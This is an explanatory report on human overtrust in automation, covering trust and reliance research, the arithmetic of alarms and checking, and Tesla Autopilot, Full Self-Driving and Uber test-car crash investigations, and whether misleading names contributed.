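# Overtrust in AI in driving, medicine and other safety-critical uses, and how misleading descriptions contribute to it

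## Overtrust, reliance and how a description can change them

Overtrust is trust in a system that exceeds the system's actual reliability for the task at hand. Psychologists and engineers have studied it among pilots, ships' crews and process plant operators, and more recently among drivers, doctors and chatbot users. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work still cites, opens with two accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over while it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trusting automation too little leads to financial loss more often than to deaths. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.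 *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report from CSET at Georgetown University, describes harm from overreliance on AI systems that ranges from false legal accusations to death.

Most people who use such a system cannot inspect it. They know it from using it and from its description, which includes its name, its advertising, its accuracy figure and the words people use for what it does. A misleading description is therefore an obvious possible cause when somebody overtrusts a machine, but it is rarely the only one, and a few distinctions help to separate the possible causes.

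### Trust, reliance and reliability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the car steer, accepting the diagnosis or not checking. Reliability is how often the system does a stated task correctly in stated conditions. A steering system can be much less reliable in snow than on a dry motorway, so a single reliability figure is of little use without its conditions.

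How much people rely on a system depends on more than how much they trust it. A pilot may trust an automatic mode but have no time to switch it on, and an operator may find that setting up a machine takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In a study of an in-car navigation aid that Lee and See describe, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew, where they were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. People also rely on systems they do not especially trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons.

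Overreliance, a behaviour, is therefore weak evidence of overtrust, an attitude. Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to sort 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the yearly number involving overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025. Their label covers any case in which people relied on a system without adequate checking or supervision, so we can't tell from the count how many of those people thought the system was better than it was and how many were in a hurry.

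Trust can also differ from a system's reliability. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, while overtrust exceeds it and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add that trust can be too coarse even when it is right on average. They say trust has low functional specificity when it does not distinguish one function from another, as when a driver trusts a car's steering because its cruise control has worked well. Trust that does not drop when fog comes in has low temporal specificity. Trust also has inertia, so a fault reduces it most sharply at once but continues to affect it afterward.

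The field describes the resulting behaviours using terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, and the term doesn't imply malice. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a job by designers and managers without regard for the people left in it. The term "abuse" is useful because "misuse" on its own places the fault with the user.

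### Errors, and the figures that describe them

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, makes the standard distinction between the commission and omission errors that result. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. An experiment on mammograms tested radiologists for this error. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. Drivers mostly make omission errors. In some crashes of Tesla cars with Autopilot switched on, the car gave no warning and the driver did not brake.

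How much a user should trust an alarm, or the absence of one, depends on figures that people easily confuse. Suppose a scan for a disease has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 of every 100 people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it clears 90 of every 100 people who do not. If 10,000 people are screened and 100 of them are ill, the scan correctly flags 90 ill people and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8 per cent. In a specialist clinic where 2,000 of every 10,000 patients are ill, the same scan gives 1,800 correct alarms out of 2,600, or about 69 per cent.

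A brochure could truthfully call the scan 90 per cent accurate in both places, although in the first, a device that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate. A doctor there should treat an alarm as a reason for another test, but the scan is right about 8,910 of the 8,920 people it clears. Calibrated trust in the scan therefore means doubting its alarms a good deal and its all-clears very little, and no single accuracy figure can convey that difference.

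When a condition is rare, an alarm designed to miss few cases gives many false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley blame many false alarms on designers who balance them against misses without considering how rare the condition is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who found that a person with an alarm may do better than the person alone only if false alarms are fairly infrequent. When false alarms are more frequent, people start to ignore the alarm, so even a highly sensitive system gives little protection.

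### Who is driving

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines six levels of automation by how they divide the driving between human and system. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or intervene momentarily. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, while the human must supervise at all times. At Level 3 the system drives, but the human must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere.

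These levels assign roles to the driver and the system; they don't grade the system's quality, though they sound as if they do. A Level 2 system that goes wrong once in a million miles is still Level 2 if its design relies on a person to monitor the road, and ISO and SAE state that a driver who neglects to do so still has the role of driver. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Levels 0 to 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor".

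The roles of driver and system are fairly simple, but the everyday words for them are confusing. ISO and SAE list "self-driving" and "autonomous" among their deprecated terms. NHTSA avoids "self-driving" even for the higher levels, because people too often draw false conclusions from it about what today's drivers must do. Yet the agency's own example of a Level 2 technology is "highway pilot", and few buyers would guess from that phrase that the human is driving. The Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* clearly tells motorists that they are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. But it also lists emergency braking as a Level 2 feature, although ISO and SAE leave emergency braking out of their classification because it acts only for a moment. Even official bodies that don't sell cars have trouble with these terms, so some confusion among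 drivers would exist without any advertising.

### When checking pays

Supervision costs attention, and a sensible person does not check everything. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one use of the system, as the user believes it to be. Let *L* be the loss if a failure goes uncaught, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check catches every failure, checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses, each failure causes a loss of 10,000, and checking costs 5 per use. The expected loss without checking is 10 per use, so a user who knows the true failure rate will check. If the maker leads the user to believe that the system fails once in 10,000 uses, the user expects a loss of only 1 per use and stops checking. The true expected loss is still 10, so the user is on average 5 worse off per use, despite reasoning correctly from the believed rate. *Operators' automation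 usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) counts this kind of mistake, a wrong estimate of what the automated or the manual option is worth, among the causes of misuse.

The threshold in this example is a believed rate of 1 in 2,000. A claim that moved the user's belief from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500 would raise trust but not change behaviour, because the expected loss would still be above 5. A slightly stronger claim that moved the belief past 1 in 2,000 would end supervision altogether. A study may therefore find that a description changes what people believe about a system without showing that it changes what they do. For someone near the threshold, however, a small shift in belief can have a large effect on behaviour.

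Users may take a long time to learn from experience that a system fails more often than advertised. Suppose a system is advertised as failing once in 10,000 uses but actually fails once in 1,000. About 37 per cent of users will get through their first thousand uses without a failure, compared with about 90 per cent if the advertised rate were true. A thousand uses without a failure are therefore weak evidence for the advertised rate, since they are only about two and a half times as likely at that rate as at the true one.

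The same calculation shows how people can stop checking without overtrusting the machine. If other work raises the cost of a check from 5 to 12, a user with a perfectly accurate belief about the machine will stop. At the original cost of 5, so will a user whose checks catch only four failures in ten, because each check then saves only 4. Ibrahim and colleagues name the corresponding factors: how correct people think the model is, how correct they think they would be themselves, and what is at stake. People can also misjudge the stakes. For example, a driver who considers only the danger to the car's occupants leaves the harm to pedestrians out of *L*.

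Researchers dispute how much poor monitoring should be called complacency. Neville Moray, in work that Lee and See discuss, argued that operators who check a reliable machine only occasionally may be striking the best balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance of failure. Even an operator who checked at the best possible rate would miss some failures. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* measured how efficiently participants in a flight simulation divided their attention. The best pattern of looking in that task was the same however reliable the automation was, and participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. This is some evidence against Moray's defence, at least for this task. But a missed failure alone does not show complacency, because that judgement also requires knowing what good monitoring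 would have looked like.

### How a description could act

A description might change this calculation in several ways. These are hypotheses, and crash records, experiments and clinical studies may or may not support them.

**A description sets expectations before a new user has seen the system perform.** In an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), operators who had read a written account of what the automation was for began with high trust based on that purpose. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) found that a rumour that understated the number of false alarms counteracted the slowing. This finding is the closest thing in Lee and See's review to a test of a misleading accuracy figure. Overselling can also lead to disuse, because people who expect perfect automation may abandon it when they see it err.

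**A description can make people think a system works in more situations than it does.** A name applies to the whole system, even though its reliability varies by function and place. Lee and See warn that people who put a machine in the wrong category form distorted expectations of what it can do. A driver who thinks of a motorway assistant as a "car that drives itself" may use it in a town. A correct accuracy figure can also mislead, if a hospital assumes that a result from one group of patients will hold for another. In several laboratory studies, however, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This effect of descriptions should therefore matter most where users cannot see the parts of a system working separately.

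**A description can change what users think their role is.** "Assist" implies that the person still has to do the job, while "self-driving" suggests that they don't. Someone who has misunderstood their role does not consider whether checking is worth the effort, because checking seems to be the machine's job or nobody's. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases, but different factors influenced the decision to delegate. The experimenters suggested that people feel fully responsible when their partner is a machine and share the responsibility when it is a person. If they are right, words that make software sound like a colleague could lead people to supervise it less, even if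 their estimate of its error rate stays the same.

When a system's name contradicts its manual, buyers may dismiss the manual's warnings as a legal formality. But the contradiction could just as well make them wary. Lee and See expect people to trust a system less when the things they know about it do not fit together.

### The rival causes

Each of these effects has a competing explanation that doesn't involve misleading descriptions. When a system performs well for a long time, people learn that nothing bad happens when they look away. As they come to trust the system, they monitor it less and see fewer of its faults, so their trust may grow even while occasional faults occur.

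**Workload** has the strongest experimental support of the four. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks, and the participants became poor at detecting its failures. In an earlier study, people who only had to monitor caught almost all the failures. To test whether inexperience or unrealistically frequent failures explained the 1993 result, the researchers repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, and then with infrequent faults, and found the same thing. A trusting temperament does not explain the result either. In another study, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 per cent of failures when reliability was constant, while low scorers detected only 18.7 per cent.

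Interface design affects what a person can notice. According to Parasuraman and Riley, how people monitor a system depends partly on how conspicuously it displays its state. Some systems are also harder to learn about than others. A doctor can compare an AI's mark with the scan underneath it, but a driver can find out how well a car steers itself only by letting it steer. An interface can also work as a description of the system, because one that requires nothing from the user implies that the user has nothing to do.

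**Boredom** lets people's attention wander even when everything they believe about the machine is accurate. The laboratory evidence for it is mixed. The people who had only a display to watch caught almost all failures, even though the work is dull, but a laboratory session is much shorter than a year of commuting. Participants in a flight simulation were substantially better at catching failures after they did an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, which supports some effect of this kind.

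A description can also work through these causes. Lee and See note that a small difference in initial trust may determine whether a person switches the automation on, and only those who do so gather reasons to trust it. A name that matters only in the first week might therefore still have consequences a year later, or its effect might fade over a year of use. A single accident cannot show which is true, because the name, the clean record and the undemanding interface are all present together. Finding out requires comparisons that change only the description of the same machine, or cases in which people looked away even though the description was modest.

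## Tesla Autopilot: what the crash investigations found

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classifies the pair as a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it at all times. The company also sells Full Self-Driving, which can steer through city streets but is still Level 2, despite its name.

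Tesla told drivers what Autopilot required of them. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida on a fatal 2019 crash at Key Largo, lists the warnings in a 2019 Model S. The driver had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen while parked. Each time Autosteer came on, a message told the driver to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, "with a fully attentive driver". But drivers could also turn Autopilot on elsewhere, including on two-lane county roads.

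The car checked that the driver was supervising by sensing hands on the steering wheel, but it could not detect whether the driver was looking at the road. A driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout" and lost the use of Autopilot, though the driver in the Key Largo case often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again.

### The 956 crashes

NHTSA's investigation began with Teslas that crashed at scenes attended by emergency responders. In June 2022 the agency upgraded it from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA22002. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, they had in-depth evidence such as onboard video, event recorders and data logs. For the 510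 from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for some.

They kept 467 crashes and set aside 489.

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept:** front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| **Kept:** loss of grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| **Kept:** driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
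| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little evidence to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |

The investigators set aside 16 of the 29 fatal crashes in which Autopilot was alleged to be involved. A newspaper that counted all 29 would have reported more than twice as many as the 13 the investigators considered relevant.

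The frontal crashes, which killed 14 people, bear most directly on overtrust. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. It was ten seconds or more in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42 and less than two seconds in 8. The driver had at least five seconds to react in 59 of the 109 crashes, and a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 510 feet in that time. Investigators could also reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than one second before the crash or not at all in 82 per cent of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78 per cent. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. An attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

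These are omission errors, and there are many of them, but crashes are a biased sample of driving. Drivers who looked up in time did not crash, so we cannot infer from the 82 per cent how often people stop watching when Autopilot is on. NHTSA also gave no matching figure for cars without driver assistance, and people who run into a plainly visible truck in an ordinary car often haven't braked much either. The finding that counts most against Tesla is that the drivers in these crashes had met its own criteria for driver engagement, as they stood before a recall in December 2023. By those criteria they were supervising, yet in most of the incidents where investigators could reconstruct the response, the driver braked in the last second or not at all.

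The 111 steering crashes involved a different kind of mistake. A driver who turned the wheel hard or often enough switched Autosteer off while the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering and drifted out of its lane. The detailed analysis included 55 such crashes, 43 of which happened less than five seconds after the override. These drivers may have understood how well Autosteer worked but not known that it was off. NHTSA thought driver disengagement, combined with the system's design, contributed to these crashes too. The 145 low-traction crashes mostly happened on wet roads, in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations for the system. The drivers seem to have trusted the system just as much when conditions got worse, although people can also misjudge a wet road when driving without it.

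### The mismatch and the name

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, blames a mismatch between Autopilot's weak driver engagement system and its permissive operating capabilities. Autopilot was easy to switch on, took a large share of control over the car, and could be used in conditions it wasn't meant for. Each problem made the other worse, because Autopilot steered well enough for people to look away and checked their attention too little to stop them. Drivers have to keep watching a system that steers badly so they can correct it, and a strict attention check can keep them watching one that steers well. According to the summary, the mismatch opened a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

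NHTSA reached this view partly by comparing Tesla with other makers of Level 2 systems. It sent them requests for information, evaluated vehicles hands-on, and judged Tesla "an industry outlier". One difference was that Autopilot resisted when a driver nudged the wheel, and Autosteer then switched off. The other systems the agency tested let the driver steer, suspended lane centring and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from staying involved, because they had to overcome the resistance and then turn Autosteer back on.

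The agency also compared the system's name with those other makers used. It wrote that "Autopilot" "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" rather than implying an assistance feature, and that the term may lead drivers to overestimate what the automation can do and trust it too much. Other makers generally used words like "assist", "sense" or "team", which suggest that the driver and the car work together.

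NHTSA's view that the name "Autopilot" may mislead drivers is a plausible expert judgment, but the agency did not measure the name's effect. It compared whole designs, and Tesla's differed from the others in its steering, attention checks and ease of engagement as well as its name. If Tesla drivers were less attentive than other drivers, any of these could be the reason. Isolating the name's effect would take a comparison in which only the name differed, or at least a survey of what the name suggests to people, and the agency ran neither. Its closing summary attributed drivers' greater confidence to "higher control authority and ease of engagement" and did not mention the name. The pretrial order in the Key Largo case later overstated the agency's view, stating that NHTSA had determined that the term is "itself misleading", when the agency had written only that it may mislead.

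The crash data are therefore fairly good evidence of a design problem, since drivers stopped supervising the system and the check meant to detect this failed to do so. The data are also consistent with the claim that the name "Autopilot" contributed, but they would look much the same if Tesla had called the system "Lane Assist" and changed nothing else.

### The recall and the investigations that followed

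On 12 December 2023, after several conversations with the agency, Tesla filed recall 23V838, covering 2,031,220 vehicles. In the filing, Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was meant to make warnings to drivers more effective and reduce confusion about which features were on, but it did not confine Autopilot to the types of road it was designed for.

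NHTSA doubted that the remedy was enough, and on 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22002, it opened a recall query, RQ24009. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that had received the remedy, none involving injuries, and worrying results from the agency's preliminary tests of remedied cars. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could readily reverse it. Tesla had also issued other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and the agency wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

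Twenty crashes in under five months are weak evidence of whether the remedy worked or failed. The rate is lower than the 18 a month that investigators counted in the year to August 2023 (216 crashes of these types), but the agency gave no mileage and offered the 20 as a reason to investigate, not as a complete count. The opt-in is a more telling problem, because the drivers who most need a stricter check on their attention are probably not the ones who will volunteer for it.

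A separate investigation concerns Full Self-Driving. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports on nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this safeguard appears to have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3.2 million vehicles,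 according to Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*.

EA26002 deals with Tesla's descriptions far more directly than EA22002 did. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability or automation than the system has. One is the slogan "Drives for You" on Tesla's website, which has a footnote in smaller print about active supervision. Another is Tesla's claim that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". When somebody wrote that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". He also replied "Depending on context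 of surrounding traffic, yes" to a user who asked about texting at the wheel.

Some of these statements cannot have influenced the drivers in question. The exchange about texting concerns software version 14.2.1, and even the earlier version 13.2.1 dates from December 2024, more than a year after the fatal crash. In the letter, Tesla was also asked for any research it has on how well owners understand the system's limits, which would be better evidence than the slogans. It was also asked about design choices, such as a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver might have missed that alert regardless of what Musk had written. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

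### The crash at Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best-documented case of what a driver believed about Autopilot, because the driver, George McGee, testified about it at length. Crash statistics do not record drivers' beliefs.

McGee bought a Model S in early 2019, with the most advanced driver-assistance package, to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road that ends in a T-intersection. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles an hour off the highway, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message warned that the cruise control would not brake while the driver was overriding it. McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked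 Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not apply the emergency brakes. It went through the intersection and struck the Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, McGee testified to knowing that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that the car would not stop for stop signs or traffic lights, and that staying in control was the driver's job. But the court also says McGee thought that if a parked car was in the way, the Tesla "would stop and not hit it". McGee testified at the trial, "I trusted the technology too much", as Condon (2025) reports in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*.

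McGee overtrusted only the car's handling of obstacles, and was right about stop signs. That doesn't fit the usual worry about the name "Autopilot" very well, because someone misled in the way NHTSA described would think the car was in charge, and McGee knew it wasn't. A closer match is Musk's statement in September 2016 that Tesla's radar would detect anything dense in the car's path and brake for it, and that "it actually doesn't matter what the object is". But there is no evidence that McGee heard this, or saw a Tesla commercial in which the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". McGee recalled looking at information on the vehicle and probably watching videos online or on Tesla's website, one of which showed people driving hands-free. Descriptions very likely contributed to the mistaken belief, but nobody has established which ones.

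The plaintiffs' expert on human factors, Mary Cummings, blamed complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do, but conceded that she had no study or data to support the opinion that the name confused users. The plaintiffs did have a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

The evidence on the engagement system is better. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months of ownership, many of them less than ten minutes apart. On the final drive McGee had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have caused another strikeout. After so many strikeouts McGee probably knew that the car needed a supervisor, but a check is hard to call effective if a driver can fail it 23 times and keep using Autopilot. Cummings thought the 2023 recall remedy would probably have prevented the crash, because it would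 probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

Before the trial, Tesla said that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it (Fortune, 2025). Its motion to overturn the verdict still blamed the driver, arguing that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, so the cruise control was not controlling the speed, and that the car had detected hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds (Tesla, 2025). Tesla said that emergency braking in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that no car on the market would have stopped for the side of an SUV parked off the road. It added that only one model of that year restricted its system to mapped roads and only four monitored the driver with a camera. Tesla also objected that NHTSA had formed its opinion about the mismatch five years after the accident, and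 said that the system had met the industry standards of its time.

Parts of Tesla's defence are strong. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have looked down for the phone in any car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Tesla's argument about the accelerator is weaker. McGee never pressed the pedal down by more than 20 per cent, the car kept steering itself at that level, and a driver can speed up a little while still relying on the car to brake in an emergency. The two sides mainly disagreed about what sort of driver McGee was. Tesla described a reckless driver whom no extra safeguard would have changed, while the plaintiffs described a complacent one who reached for the phone because the car seemed to be handling the driving. McGee's testimony supports the plaintiffs' account, but McGee gave it after a fatal crash, when complacency was also the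 more forgivable explanation.

In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and put most of the blame on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The awards against Tesla were $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal, which describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. After the verdict, Tesla contested the liability claims of defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs' lawyers attacked the name "Autopilot" at trial, but a jury can accept both claims without deciding whether the name misled anyone.

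In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is listed as pending by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting the company in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the same court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

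### Tesla's published crash rates

Tesla also defends Autopilot with statistics. Its Vehicle Safety Report purported to show that its cars were far safer with Autopilot in use than without it, and Musk had said in October 2016 that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. If that is right, Autopilot could be preventing many more crashes than the few hundred that have happened with it in use.

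NHTSA objected that Tesla does not know how often its cars crash. Tesla receives data on a crash only if the car has a mobile connection and the impact has not damaged the antenna. Even then, it mostly receives data only on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive device, such as a seat-belt pretensioner. It usually states its crash rates as miles driven per such deployment. The agency found that only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. It also found that Tesla's data link had missed some crashes that happened with Autopilot on.

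That gap distorts comparisons between Tesla's crash rate and a national one. A car that crashes as often as the average car will appear about 5.6 times as safe (1 ÷ 0.18) if its maker counts only crashes in which airbags deploy and the national figure counts all police-reported crashes. Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven by hand avoids this error, since Tesla counts both by airbag deployments. But Autosteer is meant for highways, while hand-driven miles also include town streets and junctions, so the two rates could differ because of the roads rather than the system.

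Missing data can also make Tesla look worse than other makers. Most of the others that NHTSA asked learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims, so a company with a data link may hear about more of its crashes. NHTSA replied that this did not fully explain the difference, and that it had not relied on a simple comparison of counts. It based its finding on what happened in each crash, such as how long the hazard was visible and what the driver did. Those facts don't depend on the true crash rate. A system could reduce crashes overall and still lead some drivers to trust it in situations it can't handle.

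### The crash in Katy

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software had been on. The crash looked like a clear case of a driver trusting the car too much.

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal transport accident investigator, confirms that the driver of a Tesla that crashed into a Texas home had engaged Full Self-Driving. But the car's data show that the driver then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and that the car was doing more than 70 miles an hour in a 30 zone when it crashed. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* adds that the driver claimed to have passed out, and that the driver's phone contained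 a search for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough".

A driver who presses the accelerator to the floor is overriding the software's control of speed. If the search means what it seems to mean, this driver found the system too cautious, which is closer to distrust than to overtrust. Other explanations remain possible, including a medical emergency or a foot on the wrong pedal, but none of them requires the driver to have overestimated the system. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, although some headlines announced one.

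The Katy crash also differs from the one in Key Largo. Both drivers pressed the accelerator, but McGee, in Key Largo, pressed it lightly, kept Autosteer on and expected the car to brake for obstacles. Telling such cases apart requires pedal data, logs and preferably the driver's own account, and official tallies rarely include all three. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use. For EA26002, it asks about any crash in poor visibility in which Full Self-Driving was on at any time in the last 15 seconds, even if the driver overrode the system just before impact. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on partly redacted federal records. Those three crashes can't count as evidence of overtrust until someone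 publishes how the drivers were using the pedals and where they were looking.

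## Inattention without a misleading name: the Uber test car and Ford BlueCruise

Two investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) suggest that people who know a driving system's limits, or who use one with a more modest name than "Autopilot", often don't watch the road more carefully. This is evidence that the name is not the main reason drivers stop watching. One investigation involved a trained employee whose job was to supervise an experimental car, and the other involved two drivers using Ford's BlueCruise, a name that doesn't imply the car drives itself.

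### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the system to do all the driving on a mapped 11.2-mile loop. An operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs and cameras.

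| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | Operator looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Software treats the object as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Software again treats it as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Software predicts travel along the next lane; the car leaves a curve, 243 feet away |
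| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Prediction switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Software treats it as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Software predicts travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Object is partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Object is fully in the car's path; software holds off emergency braking for one second |
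| About 1 | Bicycle | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

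When the software registered an emergency, the car was a little over 70 feet from her, based on the logged speeds. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and stopping from 43 mph at that rate takes about 87 feet. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and to wait a second before responding, because the company worried about false alarms. The operator got no alert during that second.

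When Uber ran its revised software on a simulation of the crash, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. With the Volvo system off, the operator was the last safeguard. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, which the NTSB concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

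### What the operator knew

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The operator looked down toward where the phone was for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, and glanced there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. On the previous lap, one glance on the same stretch of road had lasted 26.5 seconds. The operator told investigators that the phone was in a purse and that the distraction was Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at that time.

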